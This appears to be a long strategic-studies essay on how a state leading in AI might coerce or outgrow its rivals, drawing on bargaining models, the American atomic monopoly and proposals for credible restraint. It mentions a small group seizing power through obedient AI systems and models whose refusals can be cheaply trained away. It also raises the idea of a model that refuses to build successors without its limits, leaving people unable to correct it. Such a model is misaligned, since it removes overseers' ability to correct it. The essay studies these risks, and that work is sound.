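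Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that advocates of superiority confuse deterrence with compellence. They think weapons that can prevent an attack are poor tools for extracting concessions, and that Kennedy came to see this during the Cuban missile crisis.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that about 30% of attempts at nuclear compellence succeeded. They argue that leaders usually take the nuclear balance into account before a crisis begins, so it has little further effect on the outcome, but it should matter when leaders have not already accounted for it. If this is right, an AI advantage that a rival discovered in the middle of a dispute could win more concessions than an equally large one it had known about for years.

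An AI leader may also achieve more through threats than nuclear powers have, because it could carry out some of them with little harm to itself, which makes them easier to believe. Few would believe a government that threatened to destroy a city over a fishing dispute, but it could credibly threaten to shut down a port's computers for a week.

### Conceding one slice at a time

A leader that knew how much its rival would concede before fighting might never have to make a demand worth fighting over. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states dividing something, such as territory, that makes its owner stronger. Each year the leader takes a little more, and the weaker side either accepts the loss or fights a war that eliminates one of them. Each loss it accepts reduces its chance of winning a war the next year.

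Suppose the two sides start with half each, and each side's chance of winning equals its share. As in the earlier example of preventive war, the whole stake is worth 1 a year and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, so permanent control is worth 10. If fighting reduces the weaker side's payoff by 1, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

By giving way this year, the weaker side puts off the cost of war until next year, when it counts for only 0.9. That saves 0.1. A slice of size s is a permanent loss worth 10s, including the damage to its future chances in war. The leader can therefore take a slice for which

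10s = 0.1,

or 1% of the territory. Fearon's general formula for the slice is c(1 − δ)², where c is the weaker side's cost of war and δ is the value of next year relative to this one. The same reasoning applies again next year, when the weaker side is slightly weaker, so the leader takes another 1%. After 40 years the weaker side has a tenth of the territory left and war is worth nothing to it. It would then rather give up the rest quietly than be punished for resisting.

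The weaker side in this model foresees the whole sequence of concessions and still makes them, because each one leaves it exactly as well off as war would. Governments that care more about the future concede more slowly. If they valued each year at 0.99 of the year before, and war destroyed the same fraction of the total value, the yearly concession would shrink to 0.1%.

What happens in the end depends on how strongly resources affect military strength. Using the same starting point and a version of Fearon's model in which the odds change in proportion to territory:

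| Effect of gaining 10% of the territory on the odds of winning | What happens to the weaker side |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | It loses ground until it holds 30%, then keeps it |
| 10 percentage points | It loses 1% a year and everything after about 40 years |
| 20 percentage points | Its losses accelerate, and it has nothing after little more than 20 years |

In the first case, the weaker side gives up territory faster than it loses the ability to defend itself. The remaining territory becomes more valuable to it, until it would rather fight than give up any more. In the third case, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. Computing power could resemble the third case if chips taken from one side helped the other build better AI and then take more chips.

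War becomes possible if a single concession sharply changes the odds of winning. Fearon gives the example of territory across a river or mountain range, which an army can use as a base for further attacks. Powell counts the 1938 Munich crisis over Czechoslovakia among disputes over things that affect future power. Czechoslovakia surrendered its border regions, which contained its main fortifications, after Britain and France refused to support it. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands less than six months later, almost without a fight.

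An AI leader could avoid sharp changes of this kind by starting with a minor demand, such as inspections of its rival's largest data centres. It could then ask for a limit on new chips, and later for a veto over certain training runs. A demand to hand over all nuclear warheads would be more likely to start a war, because it would leave the rival defenceless all at once.

In Sechser's model, expecting further demands makes the weaker state resist, whereas in Fearon's it still gives way. The outcomes differ because Fearon's stronger state knows exactly how much its opponent will tolerate and never demands more. In Sechser's model, the stronger state has to guess, and the weaker one can gain by appearing tougher than it is. If AI helped the stronger state read its rival's messages and predict its decisions, the stronger state could keep each demand just below the limit. But it might also be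 overconfident about those predictions and start a war by accident.

A weaker side may have good reason to give way even when it could resist. Fighting may improve a state's reputation, but it also uses up resources the state needs to deter others (Treisman, 2004). Around 1900, Britain gave way to the United States in several disputes in the Americas, including the one over who would control a canal through Central America, while it faced a growing German navy closer to home. A country with a hostile neighbour might likewise accept a distant AI leader's terms to keep its resources for deterring that neighbour.

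### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The country that leads in AI might not have to demand anything. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers whether such a country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. He suggests that this would give it a decisive strategic advantage without aggression or any breach of international rules. He calls his conclusions tentative.

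Rich countries today cannot quickly turn money into more workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could spend its output on building more of them, which would raise its output further. Davidson thinks growth would then keep speeding up instead of continuing at a steady rate. He illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. A country twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else together produces 40, the two sides do not trade, and k is set so that they start by growing at 3% and 2% a year:

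| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

With steady growth at equal rates, the leader's share would stay at 60%. The formula cannot hold for long, because it makes the leader's output infinite a few months after year 33. But Davidson thinks technological limits are far away and an economy might eventually double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

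Trade among other countries is a serious obstacle for a leader of ordinary size. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if other countries all traded freely with each other, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. The leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with partners. Davidson thinks a leader could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

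No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on suppliers in many other countries. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader's share would stay the same, and rapid growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

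He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Copying an invention is easier than making it, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would have strong reasons to sell AI services abroad. For example, their systems could teach German workers to build robots in German factories. Germany would then have the robots and much of the ability to make more. To prevent this, Washington would have to block, perhaps for years, sales that would make Americans richer.

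Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The effort could also come from a small group that had seized power in the leading country and used obedient AI systems to run its government and economy.

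A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects less copying because, once AI systems do all the research, no people would know the important secrets and foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it was years ahead, or perhaps only months, and other countries did not attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo.

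Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses, but they matter here. In the table, the leader gains only nine percentage points in the first 20 years and another 29 in the next 13. At first, the weaker side would have little reason to fight, since it would be growing richer than ever and nobody would have threatened it. By the time the danger was obvious, power would be shifting quickly, which is when preventive attacks are most tempting. If the weaker side waited through those last few years, it might have to accept whatever terms the leader offered.

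Resources in space could make one country's dominance permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have an enormous economic advantage. Davidson thinks a country that was already dominant could use that advantage to keep its position. It is less clear that a race for space would make one country dominant in the first place.

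### When states join the leader and when they combine against it

A group of countries can reach more than half of world output more easily than a single country can, so the result would depend on which countries sided with the leader. Political scientists call it *balancing* when states combine against a powerful state and *bandwagoning* when they join it.

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), a study of Middle Eastern alliances, Stephen Walt found that states allied against a threatening power much more often than they joined it. He argued that the threat a state poses depends on its total power, how close it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. Weak states were more likely than strong ones to join the stronger side, especially when no ally could help them in time. By this reasoning, China's neighbours would be more afraid of a Chinese AI lead than of an equally large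 American one. But software can cross an ocean as easily as a border, so distance would offer less protection than it once did.

Fear is only one reason to join a powerful state. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Randall Schweller argued that states often do so because they expect a share of the gains. Mussolini brought Italy into the Second World War in June 1940, when France was close to defeat, because he wanted a place among the winners. An AI leader would have a lot to share, including medicines, cheap labour and protection against hacking.

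A lead may also be too large for balancing to work. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States was so far ahead after the Cold War that no group of states could realistically match it. He also argued that any country that tried to build up its power would alarm its neighbours long before it worried the United States. That period shows that states can accept another country's superiority for years without surrendering their independence.

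Below that level, a coalition can match the leader but is easy to break up. Suppose the leader has 40% of world output and three other countries have 20% each. Together, the three could outgrow the leader. But if one of them changes sides, the leader's group has 60%, and the other two fall behind with 40%. The leader needs to win over only one of them, and each has reason to accept a generous offer before another does.

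The country that changed sides would also be taking a risk. After helping the leader exclude others, it might be excluded next, and it would have fewer potential allies left. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might reassure the members of such a group.

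*Contra Schelling* argues that countries today depend on one another in so many overlapping ways that they are reluctant to form opposing camps, which makes it harder for a great power to coerce them. A country that buys American software and sells machinery to China has reason to stay on good terms with both. This would change if one side's AI became so much better that no country could do without it.

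That point has not yet arrived, because the best freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months. A government shut out of the leading American systems could run something nearly as good on its own computers, if it had enough chips. China, the main target of American chip controls, has neither submitted nor used force in response. Its developers have kept building their own models and released many of them openly, which gives other countries an alternative to American suppliers. If the gap between open and closed models grew to several years, the threat of refusing access would be much stronger.

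Middle powers have the most to offer while the leader still needs them. The Netherlands has ASML, and Germany and Japan have factories and skilled workers that American AI companies would want to use. Davidson's argument suggests that these countries would also gain from competition among AI suppliers. If several companies wanted to work with the same German factory, its owners might keep most of the profit, but a single supplier could take most of it.

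This bargaining power may not last, because a leader with advanced AI could learn to build the machines it now has to buy. A promise of access to future models would then be worth little. A middle power would be safer asking for things it could keep if relations went bad, such as data centres on its own territory and copies of the models that run in them.

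## Why did the American atomic monopoly bring neither war nor submission?

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not attack the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union did not submit. Experts and officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligent AI, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. These four years are the closest precedent for one state holding a revolutionary weapon alone, but the monopoly gave the United States much less military power than the word "monopoly" suggests.

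### How many bombs the United States had

In 1993 the US Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, released official figures for the early stockpile, according to Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The numbers from the Department of Energy (1993) are lower than those in NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, which comes from an American environmental group, but both start very small and rise steeply:

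| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Part of the gap may come from counting at different times of year, since the total was growing so fast.

In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for only seven atomic bombs, none of them assembled. Assembling a bomb took dozens of technicians about two days, and until 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry one. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, staged a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one crew completed the mission as planned. Supply improved after tests in the Pacific in 1948 showed how to get larger explosions from the same amount of material, and mass production began the next year.

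Very few Americans knew any of this. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, complained in 1949 that almost nobody could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Most people who argued about how to use the monopoly were therefore guessing at how many bombs the country had.

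### What an atomic offensive could have achieved

American planners did not expect the bomb to win a war by itself. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a series of war plans in which bombers would fly from bases in countries such as Britain and Egypt to destroy Soviet industry, much as they had attacked Germany's. The first plan, in 1946, also called for an invasion of the Soviet Union, though the planners hoped that bombing would make it unnecessary.

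In May 1949 a committee of officers under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently, and to kill as many as 2.7 million people. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many in the Second World War without surrendering.

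The committee concluded that the attack would not make the Soviet government capitulate or seriously weaken its control. For most Soviet citizens, it would confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would later slow it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly agreed, but they regarded the psychological conclusions as only informed opinion.

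Even these estimates were generous, because Harmon's committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target. By the official count, the United States had too few bombs in 1948 to drop one on each of the 70 areas. Still, the committee wanted to use the bombs early in any war, since nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

The war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949 expected the Soviet Union to overrun Western Europe. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, says the Allies would then have had to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, as they had in World War II. Soviet planners seem to have imagined much the same war.

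A monopoly of this kind gives its holder little reason to attack. In the earlier example of a leader whose rival was about to catch up, lowering the leader's chance of winning from 0.95 to 0.6 reduces the losses it would accept from 4 times the yearly stake to half the yearly stake.

### How Stalin responded

President Truman expected the monopoly to give the United States a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Stalin saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

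Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American project, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Soviets tested that bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months later than their government had planned but, as Holloway notes, several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

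In the meantime Stalin refused to look weak. At a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, US Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly joked to his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he might pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket (Battle 2026, *Atomic Cowboys*). The Americans had hoped the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with, but the Soviet delegation became more stubborn. Stalin called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". He feared that concessions would invite more pressure, which is also why weaker states refuse demands in Sechser's model. And he only had to hold out until he had his own bomb.

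### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. It would also inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed to ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and agree on controls afterwards.

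Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement the American advantage, according to one study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The review also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who describe these years as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people considered giving up a monopoly.

Goodwill would not have been enough, because whichever country acted first would have been exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to stop its own project and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and the inspectors might have found targets for American bombers. The Soviet proposal required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Even if both countries had complied, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb.

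An international AI consortium would have to solve the same problem of sequence if one country were already ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* likens the proposal for such a consortium to the Baruch Plan, but says policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a monopoly held by one project.

### Whether the monopoly won any concessions

The monopoly did not stop Stalin from taking risks. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Europe as a warning, but these planes lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air, and in May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade without getting what he wanted. The monopoly may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes, but he had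 other reasons to avoid a war.

It is hard to find a clear case in which the bomb made the Soviet Union give up something it already held. The best candidate is northern Iran, which Soviet troops left in the spring of 1946. Truman later claimed he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Soviet control of Eastern Europe tightened throughout the monopoly, and communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

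The United States rarely asked for more than the Soviet Union was willing to give. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, says American leaders decided in 1945 and early 1946 to keep the Soviet Union out of Western Europe, Japan, Turkey and Iran. But they had no intention of risking war to free Eastern Europe. Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, so nobody knows whether an ultimatum would have worked.

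A writer in The Spectator (1947) doubted that the monopoly would make other countries submit, because it could coerce them only if they believed its holder would use the bomb, and a peaceful country would have scruples about doing so. Holloway finds that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious but also less willing to compromise. It also gave the Americans more confidence, and in 1949 they promised to defend Western Europe through NATO.

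### The case for using the monopoly in time

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the countries in favour of international control form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined them and allowed inspections. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell argued for forcing the Baruch Plan on Moscow.

*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that Russell did not, because he meant the threat of war to prevent one. In 1947 he thought that the Soviet government would very probably give way. But in a letter the next year, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, he doubted that it would yield without a war, and thought one would be worthwhile even if the Soviet army overran Western Europe. He was proposing compellence, and accepted that it might lead to a preventive attack. He later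 called the proposal the worst thing he had ever said. Yet according to The Spectator (1996), when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied that it was entirely true and that he didn't repent of it.

Some American officers wanted to redefine aggression so that the United States could strike first. General Orvil Anderson had written that an enemy committed an act of war when it built a force intended to destroy the United States. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that attacking first would be the only generally effective defence. The Joint Chiefs forwarded its report to Truman and marked the relevant passages for him. Truman rejected the idea, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

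The loudest public calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, Anderson offered to destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases if ordered. The Air Force removed him from his post, but Time's *Background For War* reported that Americans kept discussing preventive war.

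The US government secretly considered and rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) argued that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would probably leave its army free to dominate most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

NSC 68 was still an aggressive document. Trachtenberg points out that it called for enough military superiority to push Soviet power back without firing a shot, which would have amounted to Soviet submission. In an earlier article, he described American nuclear superiority in these years as a wasting asset, because Soviet forces were growing and would eventually cancel it. Rearmament took two years to change the balance, and by then Truman's presidency was ending. In 1953 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, privately wondered whether duty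 to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. But by the end of 1954 his administration had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

According to H-Diplo/ISSF's summary, Trachtenberg argues more broadly that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars think. If so, the eventual restraint was less certain than it looks in hindsight.

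### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs was probably decisive in the first three years, when an atomic attack might have started a world war without doing enough damage to win it. The other main military obstacle was the Soviet army, which could not reach American cities but could respond to an attack by seizing Western Europe, the region the United States most wanted to protect.

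Most American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. A government that expects its advantage to last has little reason to start a terrible war immediately.

According to the Department of Defense's *Historical Trends on Preemption*, the most important reason for restraint was Americans' strong moral aversion to starting wars. It also credits the diplomat George Kennan's argument that Stalin was less reckless than Hitler, which made waiting look safer. Truman's memoirs support the moral explanation, though people writing memoirs have reason to present their decisions as principled.

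Later events suggest that scarcity was not the whole explanation. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs, according to the Department of Energy, and it still did not attack. Ruiz and Preble argue that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe. But by 1952 the Soviet Union had bombs of its own. The United States never had hundreds of bombs while its rival had none, so historians cannot tell whether moral objections would have been enough to prevent an attack.

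Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians accept uncertainty and distrust general lessons, which disappoints policymakers who want direct guidance. The American monopoly disproves any rule that sole possession of a revolutionary weapon must lead to war or submission. But we cannot infer from this one case how often either would happen, especially under a different president or against a different opponent.

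American restraint also did little to reassure Stalin, because the United States kept building bombs and planning how to use them. Patell and Guest propose a stricter form of restraint for AI, which is to avoid systems that would by default let the United States easily trample its rivals.

### Which parts of the precedent apply to AI

A government that fell behind in AI could, like Stalin, steal the technology, speed up its own programme and refuse concessions until it caught up. The leading country's generals might also find, as Harmon did, that a frightening new technology would not win a war by itself. Other features of the atomic monopoly are poor guides to the effects of an AI lead.

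The Soviet Union had four years to catch up, and the American stockpile stayed small for most of that time. In 1947 the United States struggled to make a dozen bombs. An AI leader could expand its advantage much faster in some areas, because a company that has trained a model can run thousands of copies on chips it already owns. New missiles or interceptors would still take years to build, so scarcity would probably restrain the leader less in hacking than in conventional war.

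After Hiroshima everyone knew that the bomb worked, even if few people knew how many bombs existed. The Soviet test left radioactive traces that an American plane detected within days. AI has had no demonstration as clear as Hiroshima, and a breakthrough inside a laboratory leaves no comparable trace. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but they could miss the moment when a lead became dangerous.

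The American government owned the bombs and the factories, and Truman had the final say over their use. Private companies build the leading AI systems and sell access to customers around the world. This makes a monopoly harder to keep, and a rival has to judge the intentions of several companies as well as those of a president.

Russia and China can now retaliate against American cities, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1948. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when the Soviets had no nuclear weapons, so a nuclear-armed rival should be safer from deliberate attack than they were, as long as its deterrent still works.

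Of the reasons for American restraint, the moral objection may apply least to AI. Using the atomic monopoly would have meant killing millions of people, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* infers that whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on its holder's values. The side with the AI lead might be able to disable a rival's missiles or computer networks while killing relatively few people. If moral aversion was the main reason for American restraint, that side would have less reason to hold back, and a weaker side that copied Stalin's firmness would be taking a much greater risk than he did.

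## What could make waiting safer than attacking?

Fear alone will not keep the weaker side from attacking if it expects to lose everything by waiting. Thomas Schelling gave the example of a gunman who warns, "One more step and I shoot." The warning works only if the other person also believes that stopping will save him. Likewise, an AI leader that threatens terrible retaliation for an attack must also convince its rivals that they will be safe if they hold back, even once the leader could destroy them.

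The power that makes a leader's threats believable also makes its promises harder to trust. Patell and Guest report that Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro found in experiments that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. But a state earns that reputation while others can still punish it, so its record may be a poor guide to how it would behave once they no longer could.

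Schelling thought that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. A state leading in AI would therefore have to find a constraint strong enough to bind it even when it could override every other state.

### A game between a leader and a suspicious rival

Patell and Guest study this problem with a game that has two players. The leader is either *restrained*, meaning that it would gain nothing by dominating its rival, or *aggressive*. Only the leader knows which. The game then has three steps:

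1. The leader sends a signal, such as spending money or making a promise that would be costly to break.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war costs both sides c and ends the game.
3. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to dominate the rival. An aggressive leader would gain G by doing so, and the rival would lose L.

Peace without domination counts as 0 for both sides. Suppose c is 20, L is 100 and G is 60. Without a signal, the rival loses 20 for certain if it attacks and risks losing 100 if it waits, so it attacks if it thinks the leader is more than 20% likely to be aggressive. A rival that considers the two types equally likely will attack unless the signal changes that belief or the leader's incentives.

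### Why spending money in advance proves nothing

The leader might try to show good intentions with an expensive gesture, such as funding a huge international health programme. If the gesture prevents a war, a restrained leader saves 20, so it would spend up to 20. An aggressive leader would spend up to 80, because it would also keep its chance to gain 60 from domination. An aggressive leader can therefore afford any gesture that a restrained one would make, so the rival can't tell from the gesture which kind of leader it faces.

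In an ordinary crisis, a costly step such as mobilising troops can distinguish a determined government from a bluffing one. With a decisive AI lead, this fails because the bluffing government has the most to gain from taking the step. Committing to costs that the leader must pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fails for the same reason.

### How large a penalty has to be

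A promise works differently if the leader loses something only when it breaks it. Let the penalty be m. An aggressive leader that breaks its promise then gets 60 − m, and one that keeps it gets 0. It keeps the promise only if

m ≥ 60.

With a penalty of 50, an aggressive leader would make the promise, wait until its advantage had matured, break the promise and still come out 10 ahead. With a penalty of 60 or more, leaders of both types would make the promise and keep it, so the rival could rely on it even though it still could not tell which type it was facing.

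The required penalty rises if an aggressive leader fears that the rival might build equally powerful AI later if the leader doesn't use its advantage. If the leader counts that danger as a loss of 10, the penalty has to be at least 70. If it counts the danger as a loss of more than 20, it would rather fight now than keep a promise not to dominate. A penalty above 80 would then stop it from making a false promise, because breaking the promise would also be worse than fighting now. Only restrained leaders would promise, so the rival could tell which type of leader it faced, but it would go to war with every leader that refused.

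It is hard to see where such a large penalty would come from. Breaking a public promise can embarrass a government, and Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei that suggests this can make assurances credible. But voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if their country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, and a country with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think that country would still be worse off ruling a hostile world than leading a willing one, though probably not by enough to make a promise credible by itself.

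### What happens if the leader's intentions change

Even a sincere promise may not outlast the government that made it. Let p be the chance that a leader that is restrained today will want to dominate its rival by the time it can. Waiting then costs the rival pL on average, and attacking costs it c, so it attacks if

p > c / L.

If a rival would lose 20 from a war and 100 from being dominated, the threshold is 20%. A rival that puts the chance of a change at 15% expects to lose 15 by waiting, so it will wait. At 25% it expects to lose 25 and will attack, even if it fully believes the current government.

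Elections can raise this chance quickly. If each new president has a 10% chance of being willing to dominate the rival, the chance that at least one will be is 19% after two changes of president and 27% after three. President Trump has two years left in office. When he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

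A large penalty offers some protection against a later president who wants domination. A penalty of 60 would still restrain one who valued domination at 60, but not one who valued it at more than that. Patell and Guest point out that the prospect of overwhelming power could make people value domination more, even if they had never wanted it before.

The threshold also depends on how the rival would attack. If its only option were a nuclear war in which it would lose 90, it would wait unless a change of intent was more than 90% likely. If sabotage could achieve the same result with a loss of 2, it would act at any probability above 2%. A leader that wants to prevent sabotage therefore has to be far more convincing than one that wants to prevent nuclear war.

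### What each measure would have to prove

Patell and Guest propose measures for the United States because they think it is the most likely leader, but the same tests would apply to a Chinese lead.

| Measure | What the rival would have to believe | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on starting a war | Legislators would learn of an attack in time and stop it | AI could finish the attack before they met, and a later government could repeal the law |
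| Respect for sovereignty in AI models' specifications | Every capable model would refuse to help, and so would its successors | Developers can retrain a model, and secret ones may exist |
| Assets held in escrow | The leader would lose more than domination is worth and could not take the assets back | AI could make the leader so rich that the loss would be trivial |
| Weapons that can only defend | Nobody can alter or fool them, and the leader has few others | The leader could secretly build ordinary weapons |

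Legal limits are the easiest of these to adopt. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and could oversee secret weapons programmes more closely. The wording would matter. A war powers bill from 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were expected to last more than a week. A cyberattack carried out by AI systems might not involve service members or be expected to last that long. Under current law, the president can limit advance notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances, and can sometimes give none. Legal limits would probably slow a government that respected the law, but a rival mainly worries about a government that would ignore it.

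A *model specification* is a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. The United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty, and it could have developers include this in their specifications. If every American system reliably refused to help dominate another country, the government would lack the means to break that promise. But developers cannot yet make their systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

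Inspectors would have to test the systems they knew about and establish that no others existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Even a well-behaved system could help build a successor without the same limits, or contribute to research that produced new weapons. A developer might try to make the limits permanent by having each system refuse to build a successor without them, but people might then be unable to correct limits that turned out to be harmful.

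*Escrow* means that a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. It comes closest to the penalty in the game, because it doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments caring about the leader's reputation. The main problem is making the deposit large enough. A trillion dollars is about 3% of the American economy's current annual output, but it would be 0.3% if AI made that economy ten times as large. The leader could also keep its promise only until it got the deposit back.

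Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to use AI chips as the deposit. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so it could leave them there indefinitely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to recapture the chips, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival. But the host would have to be brave enough to punish the most powerful state in the world.

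In 1986, Eric Drexler described *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon needs sensors and software to detect an attack, and both sides would have reason to fool them. The leader could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapon, and the rival could try to hide a real one. A simpler limit would be easier to trust. For example, a missile that switched itself off on entering the rival's airspace would need only to track its own position. Governments already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, but those locks don't stop the government itself from using the weapons.

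Patell and Guest also imagine automatic penalties, such as a switch that would cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which suggests that automatic penalties may still depend on other governments to enforce them.

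Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic penalties today. They also warn that rivals could use the demand for reassurance to extract promises unrelated to their survival. But they reject the objection that restraint is a favour to America's enemies, because its purpose is to spare the United States a war. They note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory during the Cold War.

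### Why doubt makes restraint easier

None of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain the leader would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But real governments may also doubt that such an advantage is possible or that the leader is on course to get it.

With the same 20% threshold, a rival that gives each of those two claims a 90% chance will wait only if it thinks the leader is less than about 25% likely to want domination. If it gives each claim a 50% chance, it will wait as long as it puts that likelihood below 80%, which modest laws and steady diplomacy might be enough to achieve.

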